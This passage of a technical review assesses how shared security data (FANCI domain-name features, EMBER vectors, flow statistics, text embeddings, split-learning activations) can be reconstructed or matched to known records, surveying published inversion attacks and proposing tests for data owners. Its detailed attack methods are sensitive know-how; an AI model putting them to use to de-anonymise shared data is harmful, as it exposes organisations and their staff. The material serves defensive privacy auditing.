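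Edit distance can be misleading even for a single name, as Holmes and colleagues partly acknowledge when they point out that it ignores meaning. For the Brother printer in the Aachen data, a reconstructed default name with the right prefix, brn, and twelve wrong digits could score as badly as 0.8 and still reveal the make. Image researchers have not settled how to measure reconstruction either. *SoK*, a 2025 review of reconstruction attacks by Wen, Liu and colleagues, found no consensus on how to define the attacks or measure their quality.

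For a data owner, the analysis's most important omission is an attacker's background knowledge. Nitz and Mandal, who propose Bloom encodings as a different way to disguise names, criticise the analysis for considering only general reversibility by machine learning, and not what an attacker might already know or other forms of leakage. The decoder was trained on real names, so it had some information about what NXDs look like, but it lacked a list of the target's departments, the naming scheme of its servers and the addresses that common software contacts. A partner university could collect much of this from public websites and its own network.

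### Guess names and check their features

A stronger test would generate many plausible names for each vector and keep those whose features match it. No published study appears to have done this with FANCI, or to have repeated the 2021 experiment with a newer generative model. But several researchers have tested the components on other data.

The DNS offers a precedent for recovering hashed names. DNSSEC, which adds digital signatures to the DNS, has to prove that a name does not exist, and many servers do this by returning hashes of the existing names on either side of it. The hashes are meant to stop outsiders from listing all the names. Wander (2017), in *Measurement Survey of Server-Side DNSSEC Adoption*, collected 5.7 million hashes of signed domains and recovered 4.5 million of the names, or 78.9%, in about two weeks with seven graphics cards. He could try every possible name of up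 to eight characters and used dictionaries for longer ones. He recovered 96% of the names under .la but only 39% under .jp, presumably because his dictionaries suited Japanese domains less well.

Names inside an organisation's domain were harder to recover. Mitchell, in *Taking the DNS for a Walk; NSEC3 Prevalence and Recoverability*, collected 889,599 hashes from 21,396 domains and recovered 44% of them in two and a half days on four consumer graphics cards. Lists of known subdomains, with over 41 million entries, recovered the most. Trying every combination of up to seven characters added 5.4% of the hashes. Attaching common additions such as "test", "vpn" or a year added 2.1%, and combining ordinary words into names like alumnivpn added another 1.6%. Most long names with random-looking parts, such as those for email security keys, were not recovered.

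A matching hash practically proves that the attacker's guess is right, but a matching FANCI vector could also have come from any other plausible input with the same features. However, unlike a hash, which reveals nothing until the guess is exactly right, the vector reveals the length, the number of parts and the number of digits before the search begins, so the attacker can skip almost every candidate on the list.

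For a fair test, the data owner would first collect the candidate names that a real recipient could obtain. One source is public certificate logs, which list the names that websites have obtained encryption certificates for. These logs may include the names of defunct services, which now show up as failed lookups. *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem* (2018) constructed new names by combining frequent labels from these logs with known domains. It also found that ready-made word lists can be a poor substitute, since only 16 of the 101,000 labels that came with one popular hacking tool occurred as subdomain labels in the logged certificates. The test should also include misspellings of popular sites' names, software update addresses and the recipient's own NXDs.

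Lists cannot contain every name, so the next step is to train a generator on the lists. The closest well-studied task is password guessing, because passwords are also short strings that people make up. PassGPT, a language model trained on leaked passwords, guessed about 20% more previously unseen passwords than an older generator. *PassGPT+* (2026) did significantly better than PassGPT by starting from a model already trained on general text. In *MAYA* (2025), a comparison of password generators, PassGPT guessed close to 40% of rare passwords and another model, FLA, guessed close to 50%. Success rates fell as passwords grew longer.

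A general-purpose chatbot would be a poor choice of generator. *When Intelligence Fails* (2025) found that large language models were bad at guessing passwords, so a chatbot's failure to recover domain names would be weak evidence that recovery is impossible. The generator needs training on domain names, ideally together with their FANCI vectors so that it learns to write names for a given vector. Results from password guessing may not carry over completely to domain names. Many domain names are longer than the passwords of 4 to 12 characters in *MAYA*, but they also contain more dictionary words, and the attacker knows their length in advance.

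The attacker can also enforce some of the features while the generator is writing. Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2025) did something similar in *Making Logic a First-Class Citizen in Generative ML for Networking*, where they used the language model GPT-2 to reconstruct traffic volumes for every millisecond from totals over 50 milliseconds. Before each step, a solver (a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can still hold) ruled out every output that would break a rule, such as the rule that the small volumes must add up to the known total. GPT-2 has hundreds of times as many weights as the FANCI decoder. For domain names, a solver could stop the generator from writing a second digit when the vector allows only one.

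The attacker runs the real extractor on each complete name and keeps the name only if all 45 numbers match. The generator then ranks the remaining names by probability. *Locality-Sensitive Hashing Does Not Guarantee Privacy!* (Turati, Kubicek and colleagues, 2023) tested a similar combination of generator and exact check on FLoC, an advertising system that Google tried out in 2021 and later dropped. FLoC reduced a person's browsing history to a short hash so that people with similar histories would usually get similar hashes. Turati and colleagues trained a generator on plausible histories, then used an optimisation program to find the largest part of each generated history whose hash matched the target exactly.

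For lack of public browsing data, the experiment used lists of films that people had watched. When random lists went into the matching step, the results shared an average of 0.17 films with the target. With the trained generator, they shared 1.77, about 12% of each reconstructed list. Both sets of results matched the hash perfectly, so the tenfold difference came from what the generator had learned about which films people tend to watch together. The experiment was small, with five targets and 15-bit hashes, and the attacker still got most of the films wrong. But it shows why counting pre-images, or testing whether an attacker can find one, is a poor guide to privacy.

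Similar evidence comes from images rather than security records. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) trained generative models to reconstruct pictures from perceptual hashes, short codes that stay similar when an image changes slightly. Three of the four hash functions, including Microsoft's PhotoDNA, use hand-designed rules. The reconstructions resembled the originals to varying degrees. The study counts even a similarity of around 50% as recovering half of the image's features, but two unrelated hashes would match on about half their bits by chance if each bit were equally likely to be 0 or 1. A test on FANCI needs to compare the attacker's reconstructions with guesses made without the vector, to show how much the attacker learned from it.

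A data owner can run the whole test before sharing anything, because the owner has the real names to compare with the guesses. The useful results are the share of real names ranked first, the share ranked in the top ten, and how often the leading candidates contain the same sensitive part, such as a product or a website. The owner should report these separately for typing errors, devices and software, since an average would mix them with random strings that nobody can recover. The owner should also run the same generator without the vectors, as a baseline. If the test recovers few names, that is much better evidence than the 2021 experiment provides, but it applies only to the candidates and generator used.

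### Network flows and program files

Intrusion detectors often use a summary of each network flow, which is a series of packets between two machines. Some summaries include sensitive fields directly, so the recipient doesn't need to reconstruct them. *Comparison of feature extraction tools for network traffic data* (2025) lists the source and destination addresses among the features a tool can extract from a flow, along with its size, duration and protocol. If an organisation shares these fields unchanged, the recipient can see which machines communicated. The contents of the packets are much safer, because a summary of sizes and times does not include them.

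*Reconstructing Fine-Grained Network Data using Autoencoder Architectures with Domain Knowledge Penalties* (Cheung and Venkatesan, 2025) is a weak test of whether a recipient could rebuild individual packet headers from shared features. It used autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then try to reproduce it, so the input already contained the header fields to be recovered. Even so, the networks almost never reproduced sequence numbers, checksums or times exactly. They did reproduce fields with few possible values, and they recovered port numbers almost perfectly once the researchers treated them as a choice among the 1,041 ports in their data. Some of this success was trivial. For example, the protocol field always had the same value because the researchers kept only TCP packets.

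Hè and colleagues come closer to a real reconstruction because their model starts from coarse totals. With the solver's help, it matched or outperformed specialised systems at filling in fine-grained traffic. However, their goal was useful network measurements, and they did not test whether the result reveals anything private about a user. A reconstructed series may add up to the right total but still place bursts of traffic at the wrong times.

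Other intrusion detection studies test attacks on something other than shared feature vectors. In *PROTEAN* (2025), participants share model parameters and prototypes, and each prototype represents a whole class of network attacks. The reconstruction attack recovered at most an average feature profile of a class, which is reassuring about sharing prototypes but not about sharing one vector per flow. *FedDef* (2022) covers attacks that recover feature vectors from the updates of a jointly trained model, but an organisation that shares its features has already disclosed those vectors. No published study appears to have measured how well an attacker can recover private flows from ordinary flow statistics alone.

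The same gap exists for program files. EMBER's features include how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs in a file. Anderson and Roth convert these counts to proportions for the classifier, but the vector also contains the file size, so a recipient can multiply the two to recover the counts. The counts don't preserve the order of the bytes, which is almost everything that makes the file a working program. The bytes in a file of tens of thousands of bytes can be ordered in far more ways than there are domain names of ordinary length that share any one FANCI vector.

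Here too, an attacker would look only for plausible files. Newer versions of the format give the attacker more to check. Besides the signature data, Joyce and colleagues added several more parts of the file header and 88 types of parsing error and warning. Anyone who has a similar program, perhaps an earlier version, could use these details to work out what has changed. Rebuilding an unknown program without a similar one to start from is much harder, and no published study appears to have done it from EMBER vectors.

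Attackers trying to evade malware detectors face a related problem. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) describes attackers who know which feature values would make a malicious program look harmless but need a real program that has them. They generally cannot calculate one from the features, because the feature extractor has no inverse and is not differentiable, so they cannot follow its gradient to a solution. They instead modify real programs step by step and check the features as they go. They can stop at any working program with suitable features, but someone trying to reconstruct a company's in-house software needs the particular program behind the vector, so success at evasion does not show that reconstruction would work.

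## Test whether learned embeddings can be turned back into records

FANCI's features are identical for microsoft.com and the misspelling mcirosfot.com. A neural network that processes names character by character would almost certainly compute a different embedding for each. Attackers have recovered whole sentences from embeddings of ordinary English text. But most of the evidence comes from general text and images, and security records differ from both.

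### Why an embedding keeps more detail

Hand-crafted features keep only what their formulas compute, whereas a neural network passes details of the input from layer to layer unless training removes them. Training a DGA detector to give correct verdicts does not penalise an inner layer for preserving the spelling of a domain name.

Embeddings usually have plenty of room for such details, although that does not prove that a network stores them. The 128 numbers in an Endgame embedding take up 4,096 bits at the common precision of 32 bits each, far more than the 79 bits a 15-character domain name can carry. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, a commercial network for text, outputs 1,536 numbers.

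Embeddings can also guide an attacker's guesses. Developers train general text encoders, the networks that compute embeddings, to place texts with similar meanings close together. An attacker can therefore tell whether a guess is getting closer to the original by measuring the distance between their embeddings. An attacker who has the encoder's weights can also calculate which small change to a guess would reduce that distance.

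Later layers tend to keep less of the original record. A detector's first layer may preserve nearly all of it, while the final output may be a single score from which nobody could recover a name. The data owner therefore has to test the exact layer whose output will leave the organisation.

### Two ways to reverse an encoder

One attack searches for an input whose embedding is as close as possible to the shared one. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference*, write the objective essentially as

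x* = argmin d(E(x), h) + λR(x),

where the minimum is over all possible inputs x. Here h is the shared embedding, d measures the distance between two embeddings, R(x) is a penalty for implausible inputs, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The attacker starts with a guess, computes its embedding, changes the guess to reduce the total, and repeats. Without the penalty, the search could end at meaningless noise that happens to have nearly the right embedding. The probability P(s) has the same purpose in an attack on FANCI.

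An attacker reconstructing an image can follow the gradient of this objective because pixel values can change by tiny amounts. Text is made of discrete symbols, so an attacker reconstructing it instead proposes many words or characters and keeps the candidates whose embeddings are closest to the target.

The other attack trains an inverse network D. The attacker collects public records x₁, …, xₙ, computes their embeddings, and trains D to minimise

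Σ d(D(E(xᵢ)), xᵢ),

where d now measures the difference between two records. After training, D converts each shared embedding directly into a record. The FANCI decoder that Holmes and colleagues built was an inverse network, although it reversed hand-crafted features.

The attacks need different kinds of access. A gradient-based search requires the encoder's weights and architecture. A trial-and-error search requires only the ability to run the encoder on chosen inputs. An inverse network requires many pairs of records and embeddings for training, but no access to the encoder afterward. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) compares published reconstruction attacks on text and finds that they all need either access to the encoder or leaked pairs.

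Keeping the encoder secret can therefore hinder someone who steals a database of embeddings. It offers little protection against training partners and classification services, because they normally have the encoder.

### Recovering text

In 2020, Song and Raghunathan recovered more than half of the words in a text from its embedding, but not their order. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) recovered 92% of 32-token inputs exactly, where a token is a word or part of a word. They also recovered full names from embeddings of clinical notes.

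Their method, vec2text, combines an inverse network with a search. The inverse network produces a first draft of the text. The attacker computes the draft's embedding, then gives a second network the draft, its embedding, the target embedding and the difference between the two embeddings. The second network produces a corrected draft, and the process repeats. Training takes a lot of data and computation. It took five million pairs and two days on four graphics cards, according to *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025).

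*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) applied vec2text to two current commercial encoders and an older open one, GTR-base, using 800 English texts of 60 to 80 characters from each of five categories. The table shows the percentage of texts recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

| Text | GTR-base | Mistral's mistral-embed | OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small |
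|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts about health | 14.8 | 31.6 | 47.4 |
| General prompts | 11.1 | 18.5 | 24.5 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 8.1 | 12.6 | 19.8 |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0 | 9.9 | 14.4 |
| Short pieces of code | 6.0 | 7.0 | 9.8 |

These rates are far below 92%, but the newer encoders are not necessarily safer. Morris and colleagues had also attacked GTR-base, and the attack's low scores against it here suggest that the set-up accounts for much of the difference. Elaasar and Lopes allowed at most five rounds of correction and kept only one draft at a time. They also trained the attack on web passages, which differ from all five test categories. The attack may have worked best on health prompts because many follow a pattern such as "What are the symptoms of…". Training it took about 61 hours on five graphics cards for each commercial encoder, which a company or university could easily afford.

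### Attacks that need few or no training pairs

Since 2025, several researchers have tried to make attacks easier to prepare. *ALGEN* (Chen, Xu and Bjerva, 2025) first trains a network on 150,000 public sentences to convert embeddings from the attacker's encoder into text. It then takes a small number of leaked sentences paired with their embeddings from the target encoder, embeds the same sentences with the attacker's encoder, and uses least squares to fit a matrix that maps the target's embeddings to the attacker's. The attacker multiplies any stolen embedding by this matrix and gives the result to the trained network.

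Zhang and colleagues' attack, ZSinvert, needs no pairs of texts and embeddings from the target encoder. It keeps 30 unfinished texts at a time. A language model generates 30 possible next tokens for each, and the attacker runs the encoder on the resulting 900 texts and keeps the 30 whose embeddings are closest to the target embedding. The first search uses the prompt "tell me a story", and later searches prompt the model for a sentence similar to the best result so far. A correction model then combines the results into one text. Zhang and colleagues trained this correction model on reconstructions of 400 documents from one encoder, and it also improved the results for three other encoders.

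In *Zero2Text* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a language model again suggests tokens, but the attacker scores most candidates with a local encoder, using a matrix to map the local embeddings into the target encoder's space. The attacker sends only some candidates to the target encoder and refits the matrix with each batch of embeddings it returns. The score combines a candidate's estimated closeness to the target embedding with how natural the text is.

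*Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Xiao, 2026) inverts embeddings with a diffusion model that starts from a text in which every token is hidden. Guided by the target embedding, a network with about 78 million weights fills in all positions together and refines them over eight passes. The network can revise any position at each pass, so an early mistake does not have to spoil the rest of the text, whereas it could in the FANCI decoder.

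| Attack | Pairs prepared in advance | Encoder queries for each text | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| vec2text (Morris and colleagues) | 5 million | Repeated | 92% of texts exact |
| ALGEN (Chen and colleagues) | 1,000 | None | Rouge-L of 38–46; 15–22 on a different kind of text |
| ZSinvert (Zhang and colleagues) | None | Up to 900 per added token | Word overlap of 50–60 |
| Zero2Text (Kim and colleagues) | None | About 2,180 | Rouge-L of about 26 on OpenAI's encoders |
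| Diffusion (Xiao) | 2 million | None | 75–81% of tokens correct |

Rouge-L measures how many words two texts share in the same order, while the word-overlap score ignores order. Both go up to 100. The test texts also differ, so the table does not rank the attacks by strength.

Chen and colleagues overstate their result when they write that a single leaked pair is enough for a partially successful attack. With one pair, Rouge-L was about 10, compared with 7 for random vectors. The score is low because the matrix fitted to one pair turns every embedding into a multiple of the same vector. That matrix is W = vᵀa/‖v‖², where the row vectors v and a are the leaked sentence's embeddings under the target encoder and the attacker's own. The text-generating network therefore receives vectors that differ only in length and sign, so it has almost no information about the individual texts. With 30 pairs,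 the score rises above 20, and the attacker can begin to tell texts apart.

With 1,000 pairs, ALGEN recovered some details much better than others. On a scale of 0 to 100 that penalises both missed and invented details, it scored about 50 for products and 28 to 34 for organisations, but only 11 to 15 for dates. In security data, a product name can reveal a weakness even if the rest of the record stays unknown.

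As Kim and colleagues report, Zero2Text recovers sentences from unknown subjects "without a single leaked data pair", but every query creates a new pair, and it needs over 2,000 queries to recover one text. ALGEN uses the same 1,000 pairs for any number of texts. Kim and colleagues also limited the competing attacks to 1,000 training pairs from a different kind of text, which left vec2text with a tiny fraction of its usual training data. Their experiment shows which attack works best when pairs are scarce, but pairs are not scarce for a partner who has the encoder.

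Such a partner can compute millions of pairs, so vec2text and the diffusion attack are better tests than methods designed to need fewer pairs. Xiao's best result, 81.3% of tokens, is an average of 26 correct tokens out of 32. Six wrong tokens would rarely hide what an email is about, but a single wrong token in a web address can make it point to a different page.

### Emails, prompts, URLs and logs

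Emails are the security records closest to the texts in these experiments. Zhang and colleagues tested ZSinvert on the first 32 tokens of real emails from the energy company Enron. One reconstruction was ungrammatical but kept the original email's mentions of St. Lucie County, printing, and excitement about a picture making money. An organisation that shares embeddings of staff emails to train a phishing detector should expect the recipient to learn what many of the emails are about.

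GPT-4 was asked whether each reconstruction leaked "any information" about the original email, and it said yes for 82–92% of them, depending on the encoder. This is a lenient test. The study does not report how often GPT-4 would say yes to a reconstruction of a different email, so some of the leakage could be phrases common to most business emails. Still, the attack took only about 30 seconds per email on one graphics card. In a separate test on web passages, the word overlap stayed near 50 for texts of 16 to 128 tokens, so somewhat longer messages would not be safe either.

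A company might send embeddings of its employees' prompts to a service that detects attempts to manipulate a chatbot. Those prompts could contain customer names or unpublished plans. Elaasar and Lopes recovered almost a quarter of the general prompts they tested exactly from OpenAI's embeddings.

URLs and log entries are harder to judge. Code is the most similar of the texts that Elaasar and Lopes tested, because it also depends on punctuation and exact spelling. The rates for code, from 6.0% to 9.8%, may be low partly because the attack was trained on web prose. A partner who runs a security team has plenty of URLs and logs to train on instead. But language models are little help with a random session number in a URL, since every value is equally likely.

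An inexact reconstruction could still reveal what software a network uses. One text in Zero2Text's tests described BACnet, a protocol for controlling heating and ventilation in buildings. The reconstruction named BACnet and its purpose, although most of the sentence was different. A similar reconstruction of a log entry would tell an attacker which system to look for.

All these experiments attacked general-purpose text encoders. A neural network trained only to detect malicious domain names or URLs may discard more information about its input, especially in its later layers, so its owner has to test it directly. The owner can reuse the candidate generator from the FANCI test, but with the attacker ranking candidates by the distance between embeddings instead of requiring 45 exact matches. The owner should also train an inverse network on names collected from other networks, because it may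 succeed where the search fails.

Elaasar and Lopes point out that their study lacks a useful control, in which the attacker receives the embedding of a different text. Like running the FANCI generator without the vectors, this would measure how much the attacker can guess. For a domain-name detector, it would show whether a correctly recovered ending such as .in-addr.arpa came from the embedding or was just a common guess.

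### Reconstruction in split learning

*A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the training cycle of split learning. In the basic version, the client sends the server the labels and the embeddings from its first layers. The server computes the remaining layers, calculates the error and adjusts its own layers. It then returns gradients, which show how the embeddings should change to reduce the error, and the client uses them to adjust its layers.

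A passive server follows this procedure but also tries to reverse the embeddings it receives. Qiu and colleagues tested such an attack on images after the network had finished training. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to produce realistic images by competing with a second network trained to recognise fakes. The attacker searches the generator's outputs for an image whose embedding matches the target embedding, which restricts the search to plausible images.

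The search first adjusts the generator's input, then the output of each of its internal blocks in turn. Early blocks control the overall appearance of a face, and later blocks control the details. At each stage, a limit on the size of the changes keeps the image realistic.

The target was a network trained on 64-by-64-pixel photographs of faces. The attacker's generator was trained on photographs of other people from the same collection. The table gives the structural similarity between the original and reconstructed images, where 1 means identical.

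| Attack | Early split | Middle split | Late split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search with a smoothness penalty | 0.731 | 0.603 | 0.310 |
| Inverse network | 0.764 | 0.694 | 0.642 |
| GLASS, an earlier GAN-based search | 0.885 | 0.801 | 0.636 |
| New GAN-based search | 0.945 | 0.857 | 0.697 |
| New search, generator trained on another face collection | 0.922 | 0.769 | 0.537 |

Splitting later makes every attack less accurate but requires the client to do more of the computation, so an organisation that keeps only one or two layers to save money gets the weakest protection. Testing with only a weak attack can also make embeddings look safer than they are. At the late split, the simplest search scored only 0.310, which might have reassured a data owner, but an inverse network scored more than twice as much on the same embeddings.

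The attacker in these tests knew the architecture and all the weights of the client's layers. Both GAN-based searches did much worse in a separate test without that knowledge. Faces were also an easy target because they resemble one another. When the images showed mixed objects and the generator was trained on a different collection, the new attack's similarity fell to 0.362 at the early split and 0.162 at the late one.

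None of these scores predicts how many domain names or network flows an attacker could recover. A single wrong character produces a different domain name, while a face looks almost the same with a slightly wrong pixel. But good prior knowledge probably helps here too, and an attacker may know a lot about printers' default names or numbered mail servers.

A dishonest server can also interfere while the network is still training. Let θ stand for the weights of the client's layers and h for the embedding they produce. If the server returns the gradient g, the client updates its weights by

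θ ← θ − η(∂h/∂θ)ᵀg,

where η sets the size of the step. The client has no direct way to check that g comes from the agreed task. Khan and Michalas (2025), in *Oops!... They Stole it Again*, class manipulation of this kind as an active attack.

In feature-space hijacking, the server uses the gradients it sends to the client to make the client's encoder resemble one that the server can already reverse. The server trains its own encoder and an inverse network on public records. It then trains a third network to distinguish the client's embeddings from those of its own encoder. The server sends the client gradients that make the two sets of embeddings harder to distinguish, instead of the proper gradients. If the embeddings become similar enough, the server can apply its inverse network to the client's data.

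In the basic version of split learning, the server also calculates the error, so it could report false progress during the attack. The attack works only during training, because a client with frozen layers does not accept gradients. But freezing the layers does not help if they came from a dishonest provider, who could have chosen an encoder that is easy to reverse. A client should therefore test the layers it will actually run and repeat the test after every update.

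### When partners hold different features of the same records

In vertical federated learning, partners hold different features of the same records. For example, an email provider might know who sent a message, while its customer knows whether the message had an attachment and whether the recipient opened it. One partner, the active party, has the labels and runs most of the network. The other, the passive party, sends only intermediate results.

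In 2024, Ye, Jiang and colleagues, in *Feature Reconstruction Attacks and Countermeasures of DNN Training in Vertical Federated Learning*, examined a case in which the passive party sends z = Wx. Here x contains its features, and W is a secret matrix of weights. They proved that the active party cannot recover arbitrary features if it knows nothing about them. Let U be any rotation, so that UᵀU is the identity. Replacing the features by Ux and the weights by WUᵀ gives

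WUᵀUx = Wx,

so the active party receives exactly the same result. The match continues throughout training. After a gradient g, the alternative weights become

WUᵀ − ηg(Ux)ᵀ = (W − ηgxᵀ)Uᵀ,

which are again the rotated version of the real weights. Infinitely many datasets therefore fit everything the active party sees, even if it sends false gradients.

The proof is compatible with the threat of feature-space hijacking because it assumes an attacker who knows nothing about the data, whereas a hijacking server starts with similar public records. Qiu and colleagues give the attacker the client's weights, which the proof assumes are secret.

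An attacker who knows that some features can only be 0 or 1 may be able to break the protection, because most rotations would turn these values into fractions. If W preserves all the dimensions of the features, every original feature column is a weighted sum of the columns that the active party receives. The attacker uses the results for many records to look for weighted sums whose values are all 0 or 1.

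With r independent columns, a sum's values for r suitable records determine its values for all the others. The attacker can try every combination of zeros and ones for those r records and check whether the remaining values are also 0 or 1. There are 2ʳ combinations, which is about a million for 20 columns but 35 trillion for 45. Ye and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method for every case. Many actual cases are still small enough to solve. In tests on six datasets, Ye and colleagues recovered all the binary features using a search more efficient than trying every combination.

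Security data contains many yes-or-no features, such as whether a file has a valid signature or a domain name ends in a known top-level domain. The attacker recovers a column without its heading, but partners who have agreed on a list of features could often work out which feature it is. Multiplying these features by a secret matrix is therefore not a safe way to hide them. The six datasets were not specifically security data, so an organisation would have to run the search on its own features to learn how many are at risk.

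### What an average embedding reveals

*PROTEAN* provides direct evidence on intrusion detection. The prototypes that its participants share are average embeddings, one for each class of traffic:

C = (1/N) Σ φ(xᵢ),

where φ is the encoder and x₁ to x_N are a participant's records in the class. The server averages the participants' prototypes and sends the results back with a jointly trained model. A participant can then detect types of attack that it has rarely or never seen. In tests on data from industrial devices and a 5G network, average accuracy on each participant's two rarest attack types was 91%, compared with 58% for a system that shared only model parameters.

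*PROTEAN* also audited what a curious server could learn. The server knew the participant's model and searched for features x that minimised ‖φ(x) − C‖². Compared with the true average features of the class, the result had a squared error of 74.10 on the industrial data and 66.89 on the 5G data, while random guesses had errors of 1,112.75 and 1,380.42. The attack's error was about 15 to 20 times lower than that of guessing, so the server learned something about the participant's traffic. *PROTEAN* considers this acceptable because the search recovered only a coarse summary of each class.

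Averaging explains part of this result. A thousand different flows can have the same average as another thousand, and the prototype alone does not show which set produced it. The protection becomes weaker as the class gets smaller. If N = 1, the prototype is simply the embedding of that record. If an attacker knows N and every record except the last, the missing embedding is

φ(x_N) = N·C − Σ φ(xᵢ),

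where the sum now covers only the known records. Nobody is likely to know all but one of several thousand flows, but knowing one of two is plausible. *PROTEAN* is especially useful for rare attacks, and an organisation may have recorded a new attack only once or twice.

The audit could not have found an individual record, because its search produces one set of features per class and the team compared that set only with the class average. It therefore does not support the broader conclusion that prototypes reveal no sensitive training data. The server had the advantage of knowing the model, but the search did not use realistic traffic to guide its guesses or try to recover records from the model updates that the server also receives.

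Random guessing is also an easy baseline to beat. Many denial-of-service attacks look alike, so a recipient could estimate their average features from public data without seeing a prototype. A stronger audit would compare the reconstruction attack with such an estimate and repeat the test for classes with one, two, five and ten records. It would also test the prototype for normal traffic separately, because that average describes the organisation's own activity.

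## Test whether a known record can be confirmed

Someone who suspects that a particular record is in a feature set can test for it without reconstructing any records. A former employee may remember the name of a server that a hospital has since switched off, and a security researcher may know which dead domain an outdated program still looks up. Either could check whether the hospital's shared feature set contains that name, or whether the name was in the training data of a classifier built from the set. Checking the shared set is usually much easier, because the recipient has the vectors and only needs to compare them with the one for the suspected name.

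### The matching attack

To confirm a name s, the attacker computes E(s) with the public feature extractor and searches the shared set for the same vector. This requires no inverse network or training data. FANCI always computes the same vector for the same name, so if the vector is missing from a complete set, the name is missing too. If the vector is there, the hospital looked up either s or another name with the same vector.

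Holmes and colleagues did not test this attack, and they rule it out by assuming that the attacker has no names that also occur in the target's data. Real networks do have names in common, because people everywhere misspell the same websites and run the same software. The published figures still allow an estimate of how often a match would be wrong.

Each of the three samples contains about 362,000 names. Aachen's names have 288,118 distinct vectors, Masaryk's have 182,786 and CESNET's have 169,921. These counts set a minimum for the number of names that have a vector to themselves. If u of the V vectors belong to one name each, and the others to at least two, the number of names N is at least u + 2(V − u), so

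u ≥ 2V − N.

For Aachen, that makes at least 214,000 names, or 59% of the sample. The formula gives a lower bound of only about 1% for Masaryk and zero for CESNET, although the true shares are probably higher.

Aachen's names may stand out because they are longer. On their own networks, the decoders averaged 47.85 edits per name for Aachen, 15.00 for Masaryk and 13.66 for CESNET, but the scores were similar after dividing by length. This suggests that the Aachen names are roughly three times as long as the others. A longer name's vector has more pre-images, but the name also gives FANCI more to count, so another real name is less likely to have the same vector.

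### How often a match is wrong

Because Holmes and colleagues deleted the names the networks had in common, any vector that occurs in two samples must come from different names. The overlap between samples is therefore an estimate of the false-match rate. The table shows how many of one network's names have a vector that also occurs in another network's sample.

| Names from | Found in Aachen's sample | Found in Masaryk's sample | Found in CESNET's sample |
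|---|---|---|---|
| Aachen | – | 11.5% | 12.1% |
| Masaryk | 32.9% | – | 41.8% |
| CESNET | 24.6% | 30.9% | – |

The article assigns some of these percentages to the wrong network. Its text gives 11.5% as a share of Masaryk's names, and its table gives 12.1% as a share of CESNET's. But the 3,462 vectors that occur in all three samples alone cover 30.7% of Masaryk's names and 22.9% of CESNET's, so 11.5% and 12.1% must both be shares of Aachen's names. The table correctly shows this for the 11.5%.

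Bayes' rule converts a false-match rate into the probability that a match is genuine. Let π be the probability, before the search, that the name is in the set, and let q be the probability that the set would contain its vector even without the name. A name that is in the set always matches, so

P(in the set | match) = π / (π + (1 − π)q).

Suppose the attacker thinks there is a 1% chance that CESNET's set contains a certain name, and the name is as likely to produce a false match as the average Aachen name (12.1%). A match raises the probability to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.121), or about 8%. For an unusual name with a false-match rate of 0.001%, a match raises it to about 99.9%.

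| False-match rate | Starting from 1% | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41.8% (average Masaryk name in CESNET's set) | 2% | 21% | 71% |
| 12.1% (average Aachen name in CESNET's set) | 8% | 48% | 89% |
| 0.001% (assumed, for an unusual name) | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

These results are calculations from published overlap figures. Nobody appears to have published a matching attack on FANCI's vectors.

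The average false-match rate of 12.1% doesn't show which records are most exposed. One of Chrome's random seven-letter lookups would probably have a false match in any large set, whereas a long server name with an unusual structure might have one in almost none. A match is therefore stronger evidence for unusual names than the average suggests, and those names are also the most likely to identify a particular server or program.

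An attacker cannot easily prove that a name's false-match rate is as low as 0.001%. Suppose the attacker has 26 million names from other networks and none of them has the vector in question. At 95% confidence, up to about 3 in 26 million names could still have it, which means a false-match rate of up to 4% in a set of 362,000 names. At that 4% rate, a match would raise a 1% suspicion to only about 20%. The match would be more convincing if the attacker also used the name generator from the reconstruction test to look for other plausible names with the same vector and found none.

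A match in a small daily batch is stronger evidence than a match in a month of data, because a larger shared set has more opportunities for a false match. A set of 26 million names has about 72 times as many as one of these samples.

Several weak matches can together provide strong evidence. Suppose an outdated program always looks up three dead domains, each with a false-match rate of 12.1%, and false matches occur independently. If all three match, the probability that the hospital runs the program rises from 1% to about 85%. A false match can also reveal nearly as much as a true one. If the attacker searches for mail7.lab.example.de and finds the vector of mail3.lab.example.de, the match still suggests that the lab has a numbered mail server.

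Embeddings make matching more reliable, because two different records rarely have exactly the same embedding. The attacker only has to allow for small rounding differences between computers. EMBER's vectors are also very specific, since they include the frequency of every byte value. Anyone with a copy of a program could probably confirm that it is in such a dataset, even if the publisher removed the file hashes.

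Network flows are harder to guess because the attacker would need to know the exact number and size of the packets. But the operator of the server at the other end of a connection has recorded nearly the same flow and could search for it.

Before sharing anything, the owner should test whether the recipient could confirm a known record by matching its vector, unless the owner encodes the records with a secret key that the recipient lacks. For each name, the owner can count how many different names from other networks, or from its own earlier data, have the same vector. The owner should manually check the names whose vectors match no others, and can withhold those that would reveal something if an attacker confirmed them.

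### Membership in a model's training data

Customers of a detection service may be able to query its classifier without receiving the features used to train it. To find out whether a record was in the training data, they would have to use membership inference against the model. Partners in joint training may have more information because they can also observe the training updates.

If the classifier uses FANCI's features, attacking the model cannot give better evidence about a name than matching its vector directly. The model receives only vectors, so it returns the same output for every name with the same vector. Let q be the share of absent names whose vectors are in the training data because of other names. An attack that flags a share t of the training records will also flag roughly the same share of these absent names, so its false-positive rate is at least about tq. A positive result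 therefore raises the odds that a name is in the training data by a factor of at most about 1/q. A direct match raises them by a factor of 1/q.

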